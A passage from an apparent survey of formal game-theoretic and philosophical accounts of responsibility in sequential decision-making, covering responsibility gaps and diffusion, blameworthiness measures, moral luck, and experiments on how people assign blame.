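- **Strategic backward responsibility** concerns one bad play. A coalition has it if its members still had such a strategy at some point on that play, and no smaller part of the coalition ever did. The strategy must also work from every point that the coalition could not tell apart from the actual one, so that its members could have known it would succeed.

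In one example, player 1 chooses between two versions of the coin game, where a mismatch is the bad outcome. In the first, players 2 and 3 each choose a side without seeing the other's choice. In the second, chance tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side. At the start, no player can guarantee a match alone. Players 1 and 3 can do so together, because player 1 can pick the second version and player 3 can copy the coin. Players 2 and 3 can too, by agreeing on a side for the first version and having player 3 copy the coin in the second. These two pairs are forward responsible. If player 1 picks the second version and player 3 fails to copy the coin, player 3 alone is strategically backward responsible.

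Baier and colleagues prove that, with perfect recall, a coalition is forward responsible exactly when it contains, for every bad play, a coalition that is strategically backward responsible for that play, and no smaller part of it meets this condition. This connects a general claim about responsibility in a procedure with claims about responsibility for each way the procedure can go wrong.

Half of the proof is easy, since a strategy that works from the start is available at the start of every bad play. For the other half, suppose every bad play passes through an information set from which the coalition can still ensure an acceptable end. The members can make any choices until they first reach such a set, then follow the strategy that works from there. With perfect recall, no path leads from one of these first sets to another, so the separate strategies can be combined into one. Every bad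 play must pass through one of these sets, so the combined strategy leads only to acceptable ends.

In the three-vote example, each pair of members is forward responsible, because two no votes defeat the proposal. After three yes votes in the open ballot, the same three pairs are strategically backward responsible, whether or not B planned to copy A. An investigator can therefore identify these pairs without knowing the voters' plans, which they would need to know to determine causal backward responsibility.

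However, the test can assign responsibility to people who did what they should have done. Suppose A votes yes, B votes no and C votes yes. C could have defeated the proposal alone with the last vote, but A and B could also have ensured its defeat from the start by both voting no. A and B are therefore a second responsible coalition, even though B voted no. The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of the responsibility to C and 1/6 each to A and B.

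The same thing happens with the four bystanders at the car accident. If the first and third help and the other two do not, Baier and colleagues name the fourth as the only responsible coalition. But their definition also covers the second and third together, because when the second's turn came, those two could have made sure every victim got help. So the third bystander gets a share of the responsibility despite having helped.

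### A sure way to prevent the outcome

This problem does not arise if we consider only individuals. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) defines a player as counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it occurred and the player had, at some point in the play, a strategy sure to prevent it. When everyone sees all earlier moves, this is the same as strategic backward responsibility for a coalition of one.

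We can check whether a player had such a strategy by working backwards through the tree. We first mark every end where the outcome does not occur. We then mark each point where the player moves if at least one of its branches leads to a marked point, and each point where anyone else moves if all of its branches do. The player is responsible if the actual play passes through a marked point.

Counterfactual responsibility, despite its name, differs from the but-for test. If B and C would have followed A in voting no, A passes the but-for test but is not counterfactually responsible, because B and C were free to vote yes.

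The usual philosophical source is the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt formulated it in 1969 to argue against it, using cases like the one where Black stands ready to make Jones kill. The formal test goes further than the principle by turning a necessary condition into a definition and by replacing "could have done otherwise" with "could have made sure of a different outcome".

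The proposal in the open ballot passes at four ends of the tree:

| Votes of A, B and C | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | nobody |
| yes, yes, no | nobody |
| yes, no, yes | C |
| no, yes, yes | B and C |

When all three vote yes, A could not have guaranteed a defeat, because B and C could still have carried the proposal. B could not have guaranteed one either, because a no from B would have left the decision to C. The proposal had already passed by the time C voted. This is a responsibility gap, a bad outcome for which the test holds no single player responsible.

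### The Board and the Governor

In Montana, a prisoner receives clemency only if both the Board and the Governor agree, and the Board decides first. This order determines who can be responsible. If the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, the Governor is counterfactually responsible for the prisoner's staying in prison. If the Board denies the petition, nobody is counterfactually responsible, because the Board could not have freed the prisoner on its own.

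If the Governor goes first, the roles are reversed. A Governor who refuses is not responsible, but a Board that refuses after the Governor has agreed is. Shi and Naumov point out that both orders reduce to the same one-shot game. A test that uses only the one-shot game therefore cannot tell the two procedures apart.

The dependence on order is easier to defend here than in a secret ballot, because the second official knows what the first decided and so knows whether a second signature would free the prisoner. But the test also clears whoever refuses first, even though that refusal guarantees that the prisoner will not be freed.

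### Seeing to it that something happens

A Board that denies the petition guarantees that the prisoner stays in prison. In stit logic, the Board "sees to it" that he stays there, and logicians usually also require that the outcome was avoidable. There are two established ways to define seeing to it when players move in sequence, and Shi argues that neither works as a form of responsibility.

Under the strategic version, a player sees to an outcome if their whole strategy guarantees it. Suppose the Board denies the petition, and the Governor had planned to refuse clemency in any case. The Governor's strategy then guaranteed imprisonment, even though the Governor never acted on that plan and nobody else could observe it. Shi objects that criminal law commonly requires a guilty act, not just a plan.

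Under the achievement version, as under strict causation and "seeing to harm", an agent qualifies by taking the step that removes the last possibility of any other outcome. A Governor who grants clemency after a recommendation therefore sees to the prisoner's release, although the Governor never had the power to guarantee it and the Board could have blocked it. In another of Shi's examples, a patient will die within a week unless a doctor gives a treatment that is certain to work. The doctor waits until the seventh day to give it. The treatment removes the last possibility of death, but the doctor deserves no credit for ensuring a recovery, since the patient could have died on any of the first six days.

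Shi combines the two versions, replacing the player's plan with the player's ability. A player is responsible for seeing to an outcome if the player:

1. had a strategy at the start of the game that would guarantee the outcome;
2. still had such a strategy at every later point on the play;
3. took the step that removed the last possibility of a different outcome.

All three conditions depend only on the tree and the actual play. In the clemency procedure, the two forms of responsibility give these results:

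| Play | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| Board denies, prisoner stays in prison | nobody | Board |
| Board recommends, Governor refuses, prisoner stays in prison | Governor | Governor |
| Board recommends, Governor grants, prisoner goes free | Board and Governor | nobody |

The definition does not close the responsibility gap in the open ballot. B's yes vote removed the last possibility of defeat, but nobody had the power at the start to guarantee that the proposal would pass. After three yes votes, nobody bears either form of responsibility.

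### Whether one form can define the other

In one-shot games, Naumov and Jia Tao had shown that seeing-to-it responsibility is enough to define the counterfactual form. A player is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it occurred and the player saw to it that they did not see to its opposite. In symbols, with C for counterfactual responsibility and S for seeing to it,

C(φ) = φ and S(not S(not φ)).

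Under Shi's definition, this formula fails for a Governor who refuses clemency after a recommendation. The Governor is counterfactually responsible for the imprisonment. But the Governor does not have the power at the start of the game to guarantee a release, so there is no play on which the Governor sees to a release. It is therefore inevitable that the Governor does not see to a release, and nobody can see to something inevitable.

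Shi proves that no other formula would work either, using a game with three players. The first player chooses left or right. If the choice is left, the second player decides whether *p* is true, and if it is right, the third player decides. Nobody can guarantee *p* or its opposite from the start, so nobody ever sees to either. Any formula built from *p*, "not", "and" and "sees to it that" is therefore true at every end, at no end, at exactly the ends where *p* is true, or at exactly the ends where *p* is false. But the second player is counterfactually responsible for *p* at only one of the two ends where *p* is true, so none of these formulas can express that responsibility.

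Counterfactual responsibility cannot define seeing to it either. The proof uses games in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue, and longer formulas require games with more turns. In *Responsibility in Infinite Games*, Cui and Naumov prove the same independence for the achievement version in games that may never end. In their example, two newlyweds keep offering each other the last chocolate. An account of responsibility that includes only one of the two forms will therefore miss distinctions that require the other.

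### Responsibility for a gap

At least one player is always responsible in one of the two forms if the game has only two players, both see all earlier moves, nothing is left to chance, and the outcome was avoidable. In such games, at every point either one player can guarantee the outcome or the other can prevent it. Suppose Ida made the move that left the outcome unavoidable. If she could guarantee the outcome throughout the play, she is responsible for seeing to it. If at some point she could not, Jon could have prevented it then, so he is counterfactually responsible.

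A third player can create a gap, as the Montana case shows. In December 2014 a state legislator introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. Shi adds the Legislature's decision to the start of the tree. If the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board then denies the petition, nobody bears either form of responsibility for the imprisonment. The Board no longer meets the first condition for seeing to it, because at the start the Legislature could still have taken away the Board's veto.

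Yet when the Board comes to decide, it has the same options with the same consequences as before. The only difference is that someone else passed up an earlier chance to change the rules. This seems a poor reason to clear the Board, and it suggests that the first condition is too strict. Shi accepts the verdict and looks for someone who is responsible for the gap. The Legislature could have prevented it by passing the bill, and the Board could have prevented it by recommending clemency, so both are counterfactually responsible for the gap. (In reality, the state House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.)

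Higher-order responsibility is responsibility for someone's being responsible, or for nobody's being responsible. Shi and Naumov think it could be useful when the person or thing that acted can't properly be blamed, as with young children and their guardians or autonomous machines and their designers. They show that a player can be counterfactually responsible for another player's responsibility, but can't be responsible for seeing to it that another player is responsible.

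In the open ballot, the gap occurs whenever A and B both vote yes. Either could have prevented it by voting no, so both are counterfactually responsible for the gap, and C is not. The conditional reading of the NESS test counts the same two voters as causes. But it is strange to blame them for the lack of a culprit rather than for the harmful proposal.

There may also be nobody responsible for a gap. Shi calls this a second-order gap and defines higher orders in the same way. Shi proves that an open game without chance and with *m* ends has no gap of order *m* − 1 or higher for any avoidable outcome. The argument starts from the ends where a gap of some order occurs and follows a path to an end where it does not. Somewhere on that path, while the gap is still possible, a player takes a step that rules it out. That player could have prevented the gap on every other play through the same point,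 so the gap of the next order occurs at fewer ends. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives a limit that depends on the number of players instead. A sequential procedure with at most *d* players has no gap of order *d*.

These results guarantee that somebody is responsible at some level, but the level can be absurdly high. Shi and Naumov describe a plant manager who sends an order to one of two assembly lines, where each worker in turn can ruin the product beyond repair. Suppose each line has ten workers, and the first worker on the chosen line ruins the product. That worker is not responsible for the outcome, because any of the other nine might have ruined the product later. Gaps then exist at every order up to the ninth, and only the ninth-order gap has someone responsible for it. Most people would blame the worker who ruined the product.

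### Elected dictators

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that, when the players know all earlier moves, a yes-or-no procedure never leaves a counterfactual gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. In an elected dictatorship, every path through the tree contains a point where some player is a dictator, meaning that the player can guarantee either result from there.

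A dictator is responsible for whatever happens, because they could have guaranteed the opposite. In one example, a dean can decide a question alone or hand it to three academics, who vote by secret ballot. None of the three can ever guarantee a result, so none is responsible for the committee's decision. The dean is responsible for it, because the dean had the power to decide either way.

A procedure can also have the opposite defect, diffusion of responsibility, in which several players are responsible for the same outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates this with the US Constitution. Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are counterfactually responsible for the bill's failure, since the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto, so each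 can blame the other.

They prove that if players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If such a procedure has two players, one of them must be a dictator from the start. An elected dictatorship does not rule out diffusion, which can occur under the Constitution even though Congress is a dictator.

Together, the two theorems imply that if a yes-or-no procedure of this kind has a gap, it also has diffusion elsewhere in the tree. In the open ballot, nobody is responsible after three yes votes, but B and C are both responsible if A votes no and they both vote yes. In the clemency procedure, nobody is responsible if the Board denies the petition, but both officials are responsible for a release.

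The theorem about gaps requires someone to be responsible for good results as well as bad ones, so it doesn't justify a dictator if only bad results need someone responsible. Naumov and Tao discuss the launch procedure for Minuteman II missiles, which requires an order from the President and two officers who turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch. If they don't, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. This is the procedure's only gap, and anyone who cares only about preventing an unwanted launch can accept it without needing a dictator.

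Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider only bad outcomes and show that the order of moves can change who is responsible. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition, each with a red, a white and a blue costume. The judges will disqualify them unless Ann and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If the three choose without seeing one another's costumes, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible if they are disqualified (a responsibility gap). If they choose openly in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, each man could have matched Ann, so both men are responsible. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible.

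Changing the order does not always help. If both officials must agree to clemency, there is a gap whichever goes first. Having players take turns also cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone moves at once, because any action that is sure to prevent the outcome when they move together is still sure to prevent it when they take turns.

### Players who cannot see earlier moves

When players cannot see earlier moves, having a winning action is not enough. Naumov and Tao give the example of Alice, who holds a short and a long straw without showing which is which, and Bob, who draws one. The other straw would have given the opposite result, but Bob could not have known which to draw. The usual fix is to require a strategy that works from every point the player cannot distinguish from the actual one. Under this requirement, neither player is counterfactually responsible after a mismatch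 in the coin game. Shi and Naumov note that nobody could have prevented the gap either, so gaps remain at every order, even with only two players.

The definition of seeing to it is harder to repair. In the stone game, both Ida and Jon could guarantee a broken window, so both should be responsible for seeing to it. But under Shi's third condition, as under strict causation, Jon is not responsible if Ida's throw comes first in the tree. Shi and Naumov use an equivalent game with coins. They consider counting an action as seeing to it if it guarantees the outcome from every point the player cannot tell apart from the actual one. Ida and Jon would then both be responsible.

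But the same tree fits a different story. A person finds an insect that is either dead or asleep, cannot tell which, and sprays it with insecticide. Even if the insect was already dead, the person is responsible for seeing to its death under the repaired definition. We could require the action to remove a possibility that was still open, but then Jon would again not be responsible. Shi and Naumov conclude that no definition based on the tree alone can handle both stories, and they suggest letting events such as the insect's death occur partway through the game. The NESS test for decisions has the same limitation, since it counts both the second throw and the useless spraying as causes.

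### Voids in committees

In 2018, Braham and van Hees used a different framework to study a kind of committee procedure in which all members simultaneously judge the options against fixed criteria. According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees proved that such a procedure must be a dictatorship if it has no responsibility voids (their term for gaps) and no "fragmentation". Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different aspects of the result. For example, one member of a hiring committee might be responsible for the finding that a candidate can teach, and another for the finding that the candidate can do research.

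Fragmentation differs from diffusion, in which several people are responsible for the same thing, so a committee could avoid one and still have the other. The two results also concern different settings. Braham and van Hees's result involves probabilities and applies to members who all act at once, while Naumov and Tao's theorem about diffusion applies to players who move in turn and see all earlier moves.

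The frameworks also define responsibility differently, and the link with dictatorship depends on the definition. Naumov and Tao mention that Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte studied similar committee procedures in 2022, using a definition based on whether people made their best effort. Duijf and Van De Putte's description of the procedures without gaps does not involve dictators.

The three-vote example shows how much the definitions can differ. With a secret ballot and three yes votes, no member could have guaranteed a defeat, so nobody is counterfactually responsible. Under the NESS test that Braham and van Hees use for causation, all three members contributed to the result. If their account allows a responsibility void in this vote, the void must come from something that moral responsibility requires besides causation.

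## From causing an outcome to being to blame for it

To hold a player morally responsible, Braham and van Hees require two things besides causation. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* their three conditions are:

1. **Agency:** the player chose autonomously.
2. **Causal contribution:** the choice was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
3. **Opportunity to avoid:** the player had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

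The first condition requires only that players have consistent preferences and can reason about how to satisfy them, so even someone who gives in to a threat chooses autonomously. The threat matters under the third condition. In Braham and van Hees's example, a car-jacker threatens to kill a driver who won't hand over the car, and says that it will be used in a bank robbery. A driver who refused would not have contributed to the robbery, but nobody can reasonably demand that the driver risk death. They call an alternative "eligible" if one can reasonably demand it.

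A player could have done otherwise if the player could have avoided being a cause of the outcome, even without being able to prevent it. Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. The second was going to shoot in any case, so the first could not have saved the victim, but could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding fire. Braham and van Hees make this exact by defining the avoidance potential of a strategy as the number of combinations of the other players' strategies under which the player would not be a cause, counting only combinations that rational players might choose. Here the only combination to consider is the one in which the second assassin shoots. The first assassin's avoidance potential is therefore 0 for shooting and 1 for holding fire, so the first is responsible. The same calculation makes the second responsible too, because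 a player's own determination to shoot does not excuse that player.

In the secret ballot, suppose a member's two colleagues might rationally vote in any of the four possible combinations. A no vote never causes the proposal to pass, so it has an avoidance potential of 4. A yes vote has an avoidance potential of 1, because it contributes to the proposal passing unless both colleagues vote no. If all three members vote yes, they are therefore all responsible, provided voting no was eligible.

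That proviso can produce a responsibility void. In an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether the loss of pay is bearable, and they buy the device if each question gets a majority of yes votes. Each worker answers no to a different question, so every question passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the purchase. Each is a cause of the purchase, and each could have avoided contributing to it by voting no on every question. Braham and van Hees conclude that all three are responsible if insincere voting is eligible, and that none is otherwise.

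### What the player had to believe

Players usually have to choose without knowing what the others will do. Most theories therefore include an epistemic condition, which concerns what the player knew or believed. Beckers compares three versions. Let *a* be the player's action, *a*′ an alternative, *o* the outcome, and Pr the player's own probabilities before acting. The condition is met if some alternative *a*′ satisfies the following:

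- **Braham and van Hees:** Pr(*a*′ causes *o*) < Pr(*a* causes *o*). The player could have lowered the chance of being a cause.
- **Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner:** Pr(*o* given *a*′) < Pr(*o* given *a*). The player could have lowered the chance of the outcome.
- **Beckers:** either the second inequality holds, or the outcome is equally likely under both actions and the first inequality holds.

The second version comes from a measure of blameworthiness that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They note that Weiner's *Judgments of Responsibility* (1995) uses "blame" in a stronger sense, roughly blameworthiness plus intention. Beckers also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which further depends on how bad the outcome was, whether it prevented something worse, and how burdensome acting otherwise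 would have been.

The first two versions usually agree, but Beckers constructs a case where they conflict. Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb. One detonator works if only the first switch is on, another if only the second is on, and a third whenever the first is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the first will turn on their switch.

| Second assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance of causing it |
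|---|---|---|
| switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| switch off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If both switches are on, only the third detonator works, and it does not depend on the second assassin's switch. Turning that switch on therefore causes the explosion only if the first is off. Leaving it off counts as a cause if the first is on, because the first detonator then works too. In the example, the second assassin turns the switch on, the first does not, and the bomb explodes. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, the second assassin is not responsible, because turning the switch on was less likely to be a cause than leaving it off. Beckers finds this unacceptable, because the assassin knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1.

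The example depends on a causal test that follows individual detonators. In Braham and van Hees's one-shot game, the bomb explodes if either switch is on. Turning a switch on is then always a cause and leaving it off never is, so the conflict disappears. With more players, however, the conflict can also arise under their own test. Suppose a worker sets a valve to position 1 or 2. In position 1, a tank bursts if two colleagues both open their taps or if neither does. In position 2, it bursts if the first colleague opens their tap. The worker expects both taps to be open with probability 0.6 and neither with probability 0.4. Position 1 makes the burst certain, but the worker is then a cause only if both taps stay closed, because two open taps are sufficient in either position. The probabilities are the same as for the bomb, so Beckers's objection still applies.

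Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition has a different weakness. Suppose each member of a highly trained firing squad is certain that the others will shoot. No member believes that refusing would make the death less likely, so under this condition nobody is responsible for it. To avoid this result, Beckers brings back the chance of being a cause, but uses it only to compare actions that make the outcome equally likely. Each marksman is then responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death by refusing, without making it more likely.

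Braham and van Hees give an example that casts doubt on this tie-break. Joan hopes to attend a wedding with two friends. One is going to a concert regardless, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do, so Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend. Braham and van Hees say that Joan is to blame for missing the wedding, but not for the three friends' failure to attend together. Yet Joan is in the same position as a marksman. The joint visit could not have happened, but she could have avoided being a cause of that failure by going to the wedding alone. She is therefore responsible under Beckers's condition, and also under Braham and van Hees's own definition in the 2009 version, unless going alone was ineligible. Perhaps we blame the marksmen because shooting someone is wrong in itself, not because they could have lowered their chance of being a cause.

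The ordering is also strict. If a marksman believes that refusing to shoot would make the death even slightly more likely, perhaps because a more accurate marksman would take over, shooting meets neither part of Beckers's condition and the marksman is not responsible.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. For a player who meets the conditions, it is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus a weight α times any increase in the probability of being a cause, both measured against the best alternative. Suppose one assassin shoots with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, each knows this about the other, and this time both shoot at once. The reliable assassin's degree is 0.9 + α, because the victim would probably have lived without that shot. The hesitant assassin's degree is 0.1 + α.

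### An empty gun and moral luck

If a guard fires at a prisoner without knowing that the gun is empty, nobody dies, so the guard has not caused a death under any test of actual causation. Heitzig and Hiller still hold the guard fully responsible. Their axiom of counterfactual responsibility gives the guard a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as for a killing.

They note that this axiom follows from three others. The argument has three steps:

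1. Move the chance move that loads the gun to after the shot. The guard knows no more or less than before, so the guard's responsibility should not change.
2. The ending where the prisoner dies and the ending where he lives now follow from exactly the same choices. If luck makes no difference to responsibility, the guard is equally responsible in both.
3. A guard who kills in this way is fully responsible, so a guard who fires an empty gun is too.

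Anyone who wants to judge the two guards differently has to reject one of these steps, and the obvious candidate is the second.

Halpern describes a less demanding way to blame people who caused nothing. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed or should have believed. If ten marksmen fire and don't know which one of their rifles holds live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, including the nine who fired blanks. A guard who thinks there is an even chance that the gun is loaded has a degree of blame of 1/2, whether or not it is.

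The second step raises the problem of moral luck. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, starts from the idea that people should not be judged for what they cannot control. Yet the penalty for attempted murder is lower than for murder, even if the attempt failed only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* points out that we also seem to blame a would-be murderer less, even if the intended victim survived only by tripping. Nagel also describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will feel only slightly guilty if nothing happens, but will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road, even though he was equally negligent in both cases and had no control over the child.

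One reply is that we should judge a decision by what could have happened and ignore the actual outcome. Immanuel Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, and Nagel presumes Kant would have said the same of a bad will. Adam Smith accepted this principle but observed that hardly anyone's feelings follow it in particular cases.

Defenders of the ordinary practice of letting outcomes affect blame can reply that it isn't just an emotional reaction to bad news. In Nagel's example, someone who has left a baby in a running bath already knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not. Judging only intentions wouldn't remove luck either, because, as Joel Feinberg pointed out, a coughing fit can interrupt a decision as easily as something can deflect a bullet.

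Luck also determines which choices people face. *The Problem of Moral Luck* recounts Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of two judges who would each take a bribe, though only one is offered one. Heitzig and Hiller's measures eliminate luck in results but not this kind. They assign no responsibility to a guard who would have fired if the officer had given him a gun, because he made no decision. One defense is that people should answer only for choices they made, but the guard had no more control over whether the officer gave him a gun than over the bullets.

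Nagel does not resolve the problem. He keeps the idea that judgement requires control because he finds it convincing in each new case, not just as a generalization from familiar ones. But if we apply it consistently, it leaves almost nothing to judge.

Part of the dispute over the guard is about words. Beckers separates responsibility for an outcome from the blameworthiness of an act, so on his account the guard can have acted in a blameworthy way without being responsible for a death. A degree of responsibility of 1 in Heitzig and Hiller's sense does not imply that anyone died. The substantive disagreement is over whether the guard deserves as much blame as one whose gun was loaded.

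### Worst cases, risks and negligence

Heitzig and Hiller's first measure, the increase in the guaranteed probability of a bad outcome, gives 0 for the empty gun, because by then the prisoner cannot die. Their other three measures take into account every scenario consistent with what the player knew. A scenario ζ specifies which of the indistinguishable decision points the player is at, what the others will do, and how later chance moves with unknown odds turn out. Let ℓ(σ, ζ) be the probability of a bad outcome if the player follows strategy σ in scenario ζ.

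**Worst case (variant 2).** Before the choice, find the strategy with the lowest worst-case probability:

μ = min over σ of max over ζ of ℓ(σ, ζ).

Let μ(*a*) be the same figure after action *a*, taken at the worst of the points the player cannot tell apart. The action's score is μ(*a*) − μ.

**Risk-taking (variant 3).** For each scenario, let ω(ζ) be the lowest probability the player could achieve before the choice, and ω(*a*, ζ) the lowest still achievable after action *a*. The action scores the largest shortfall in any scenario:

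r(*a*) = max over ζ of [ω(*a*, ζ) − ω(ζ)].

**Negligence (variant 4).** The action scores only the risk beyond what was unavoidable:

r(*a*) − min over *a*′ of r(*a*′).

In each case, a player's backward responsibility is the sum of the scores for all the decisions the player made on the play.

The guard faces two scenarios, one where the gun is loaded and one where it is empty. Holding fire keeps the prisoner alive in both, so μ = 0. If the guard fires, the worst case is that the gun is loaded and the prisoner dies, so μ(fire) = 1 and the worst-case score is 1. The shortfall from firing is 1 if the gun is loaded and 0 if it is empty, so r(fire) = 1. Holding fire carries no risk, so the negligence score is also 1. All three measures therefore satisfy the axiom.

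These measures work less well when the guard knows the odds. Suppose one gun in a million is loaded, and chance picks the gun before the guard fires. The formulas count the loaded gun as a scenario and don't discount it for being unlikely, so the guard scores 1 on all three measures. If the gun is certainly loaded but only one cartridge in a million works, the chance move comes after the shot and the guard scores one millionth. These measures avoid the first measure's dependence on timing only when the odds are unknown.

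Unlike the epistemic conditions, the measures also don't depend on what a player expects others to do. Under the risk and negligence measures, each yes vote in the secret ballot scores 1 because it might have been decisive. The score is still 1 if a poll predicted a landslide. It is also 1 if the yes side loses, as it is for the guard with the empty gun.

### Unavoidable blame or nobody to blame

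The risk and negligence measures differ when no option is safe. Heitzig and Hiller illustrate this with a simplified version of the climate problem in the 1970s. Humanity, treated as one player, can heat the Earth or not, but doesn't know whether the threat is dangerous warming or an ice age. Heating is disastrous if the threat is warming, and not heating is disastrous if it is an ice age.

Each option has a shortfall of 1 in one scenario, so humanity's risk score is always 1, and it cannot avoid blame even if it happens to choose correctly. The negligence measure subtracts the unavoidable risk of 1 and leaves 0, so nobody is to blame even after a disaster. The worst-case measure also gives 0, because the worst case is equally bad under both options. Heitzig and Hiller think it is not a serious problem if no individual is responsible, as long as some group is, but that does not help here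 because humanity is the only player.

The same trade-off arises in elections. Suppose a bloc of ten voters in a large electorate faces one harmful candidate and two acceptable ones, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If the ten support one acceptable candidate, the other might have been the one who needed their votes to beat the harmful candidate. Every way of voting therefore carries a risk of 1. The risk measure makes the ten fully responsible even if they voted against the harmful candidate, while the negligence measure gives them no responsibility even if they all voted for that candidate. Approval voting, which lets people vote for several candidates, removes this problem. The ten can vote for both acceptable candidates, which carries no risk, so both measures give them a responsibility of 1 if they vote only for the harmful one.

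### Choosing not to find out

Excusing players because they didn't know gives them a reason to stay ignorant. Heitzig and Hiller therefore add an earlier decision to the climate example. Humanity can first learn which danger it faces, but it chooses not to and then has to guess.

Under the worst-case measure, the fault lies in declining to learn. With the option to learn, humanity's best worst case is 0, because it can find out and act accordingly. Declining raises the worst case to 1, so humanity scores 1 whether its later guess is right or wrong. The same reasoning applies if the unknown is another player's choice. Someone who could have phoned a friend to agree on a meeting place but didn't is responsible if they miss each other.

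The risk measure also gives 1, but only because of the guess. Declining to learn has no shortfall, since humanity could still choose correctly in every scenario. Heitzig and Hiller do not report the result for the negligence measure, but its formula gives 0 for both decisions. Declining carries no risk, and when humanity guesses, both options are equally risky. Humanity's total is therefore 0, so under this measure refusing to learn excuses it completely.

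| Case | Worst case | Risk-taking | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires a gun that happens to be empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| throws a stone at a window that another stone may already have broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has to guess, with no way to find out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has to guess after declining to find out | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each measure gets exactly one case wrong if we want to blame the shooter, the stone-thrower and the person who refused to find out, but not the person who could not have found out.

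## How people assign blame for decisions made in sequence

Arguments about these tests often rely on what most people would say about a case. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on such cases. In some, participants rated how responsible each player was. In others, participants could pay to take money away from players who had treated them unfairly.

### Making a difference and being needed

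Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, tested two possible grounds for holding a player responsible for a team's result. Pivotality is how close the player came to making a difference, which they measured with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Criticality is how much the team needed the player before anyone had acted. In a team of *n* players, each player's criticality is 1 if everyone must succeed for the team to win, and 1/*n* if one success is enough.

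The 40 participants, recruited online, judged teams in a game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times within a time limit, and the teams differed in size and in which successes they needed. When criticality stayed the same, the ratings for a player called A rose with pivotality. They averaged 48 when two other players' results would have had to change for A's to matter, 58 when only one would have had to change, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A's result was already decisive. When pivotality stayed the same, ratings rose with criticality, in one comparison from 25 to 66. The ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with pivotality alone, 0.67 with criticality alone, and 0.90 with a weighted combination of the two.

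Under the but-for test, A has no responsibility in the case that participants rated at 48. The experiment only partly supports David Lewis's view that people have no clear judgements about overdetermination. The average ratings follow a clear pattern, but individual ratings in that case had a standard deviation of 34.

Some results also conflict with the idea that people assign blame according to a player's power to prevent the outcome. Participants judged a player, A, in two teams of four in which everyone failed. A alone could have saved the team that needed one success, but not the team that needed four. Participants nevertheless held A more responsible in the team that needed four. The but-for test and the power to prevent both predict the opposite. The NESS test predicts no difference, because it counts A as a cause in both teams. Any method that divides one unit of responsibility equally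 among players in identical positions also predicts no difference, since it gives A 1/4 in both. Participants seem to have cared that A's failure was enough to guarantee the loss in the team that needed everyone to succeed.

The NESS test does better in an experiment reported in *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012). In one challenge, a team wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. If everyone except C fails, the failures of A and B are together sufficient for the loss, so A is a cause. If everyone except B fails, A is not a cause, because B's success meets the requirement that A or B succeed. A is not a but-for cause in either case, since D also failed. Participants blamed A more when C succeeded than when B did, as the NESS test predicts. Three players failed in both cases, so participants were not simply dividing a fixed amount of blame among those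 who failed.

### The last athlete

Those teams did not play in any particular order. In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) studied order with an invented Olympic sport. Three athletes each score from 0 to 10, and their team needs 15 points to qualify. If two athletes score 1 each, the third cannot bring the team to 15. A team whose athletes all score 1 therefore has the same structure as the three-vote example, with low scores in place of yes votes.

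In the first experiment, each athlete knew the earlier scores. The 41 participants rated each athlete's blame or credit from 0 to 10. When all three athletes on a team had the same score, the third received about 2 points less blame than the other two if the team had already lost before the third performed. If the result was still open, the difference was only 0.1 points. Similarly, the third athlete received less credit if the team had already secured a win.

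In the second experiment, with 78 new participants, the athletes did not know one another's scores. Participants now blamed the third athlete as much as the others, to within 0.1 points, even when the loss was already certain. Telling participants that the athletes had competed simultaneously rather than in turn made no detectable difference.

The NESS test fits this second result well, since all three low scores are causes under every reading of the test when no athlete sees another's score. Under the but-for test there is no cause, and under strict causation only the second athlete is a cause. In the first experiment, the athletes did see earlier scores, and the third athlete received less blame. This favours the conditional reading, which excludes late decisions, over the record reading, which includes them.

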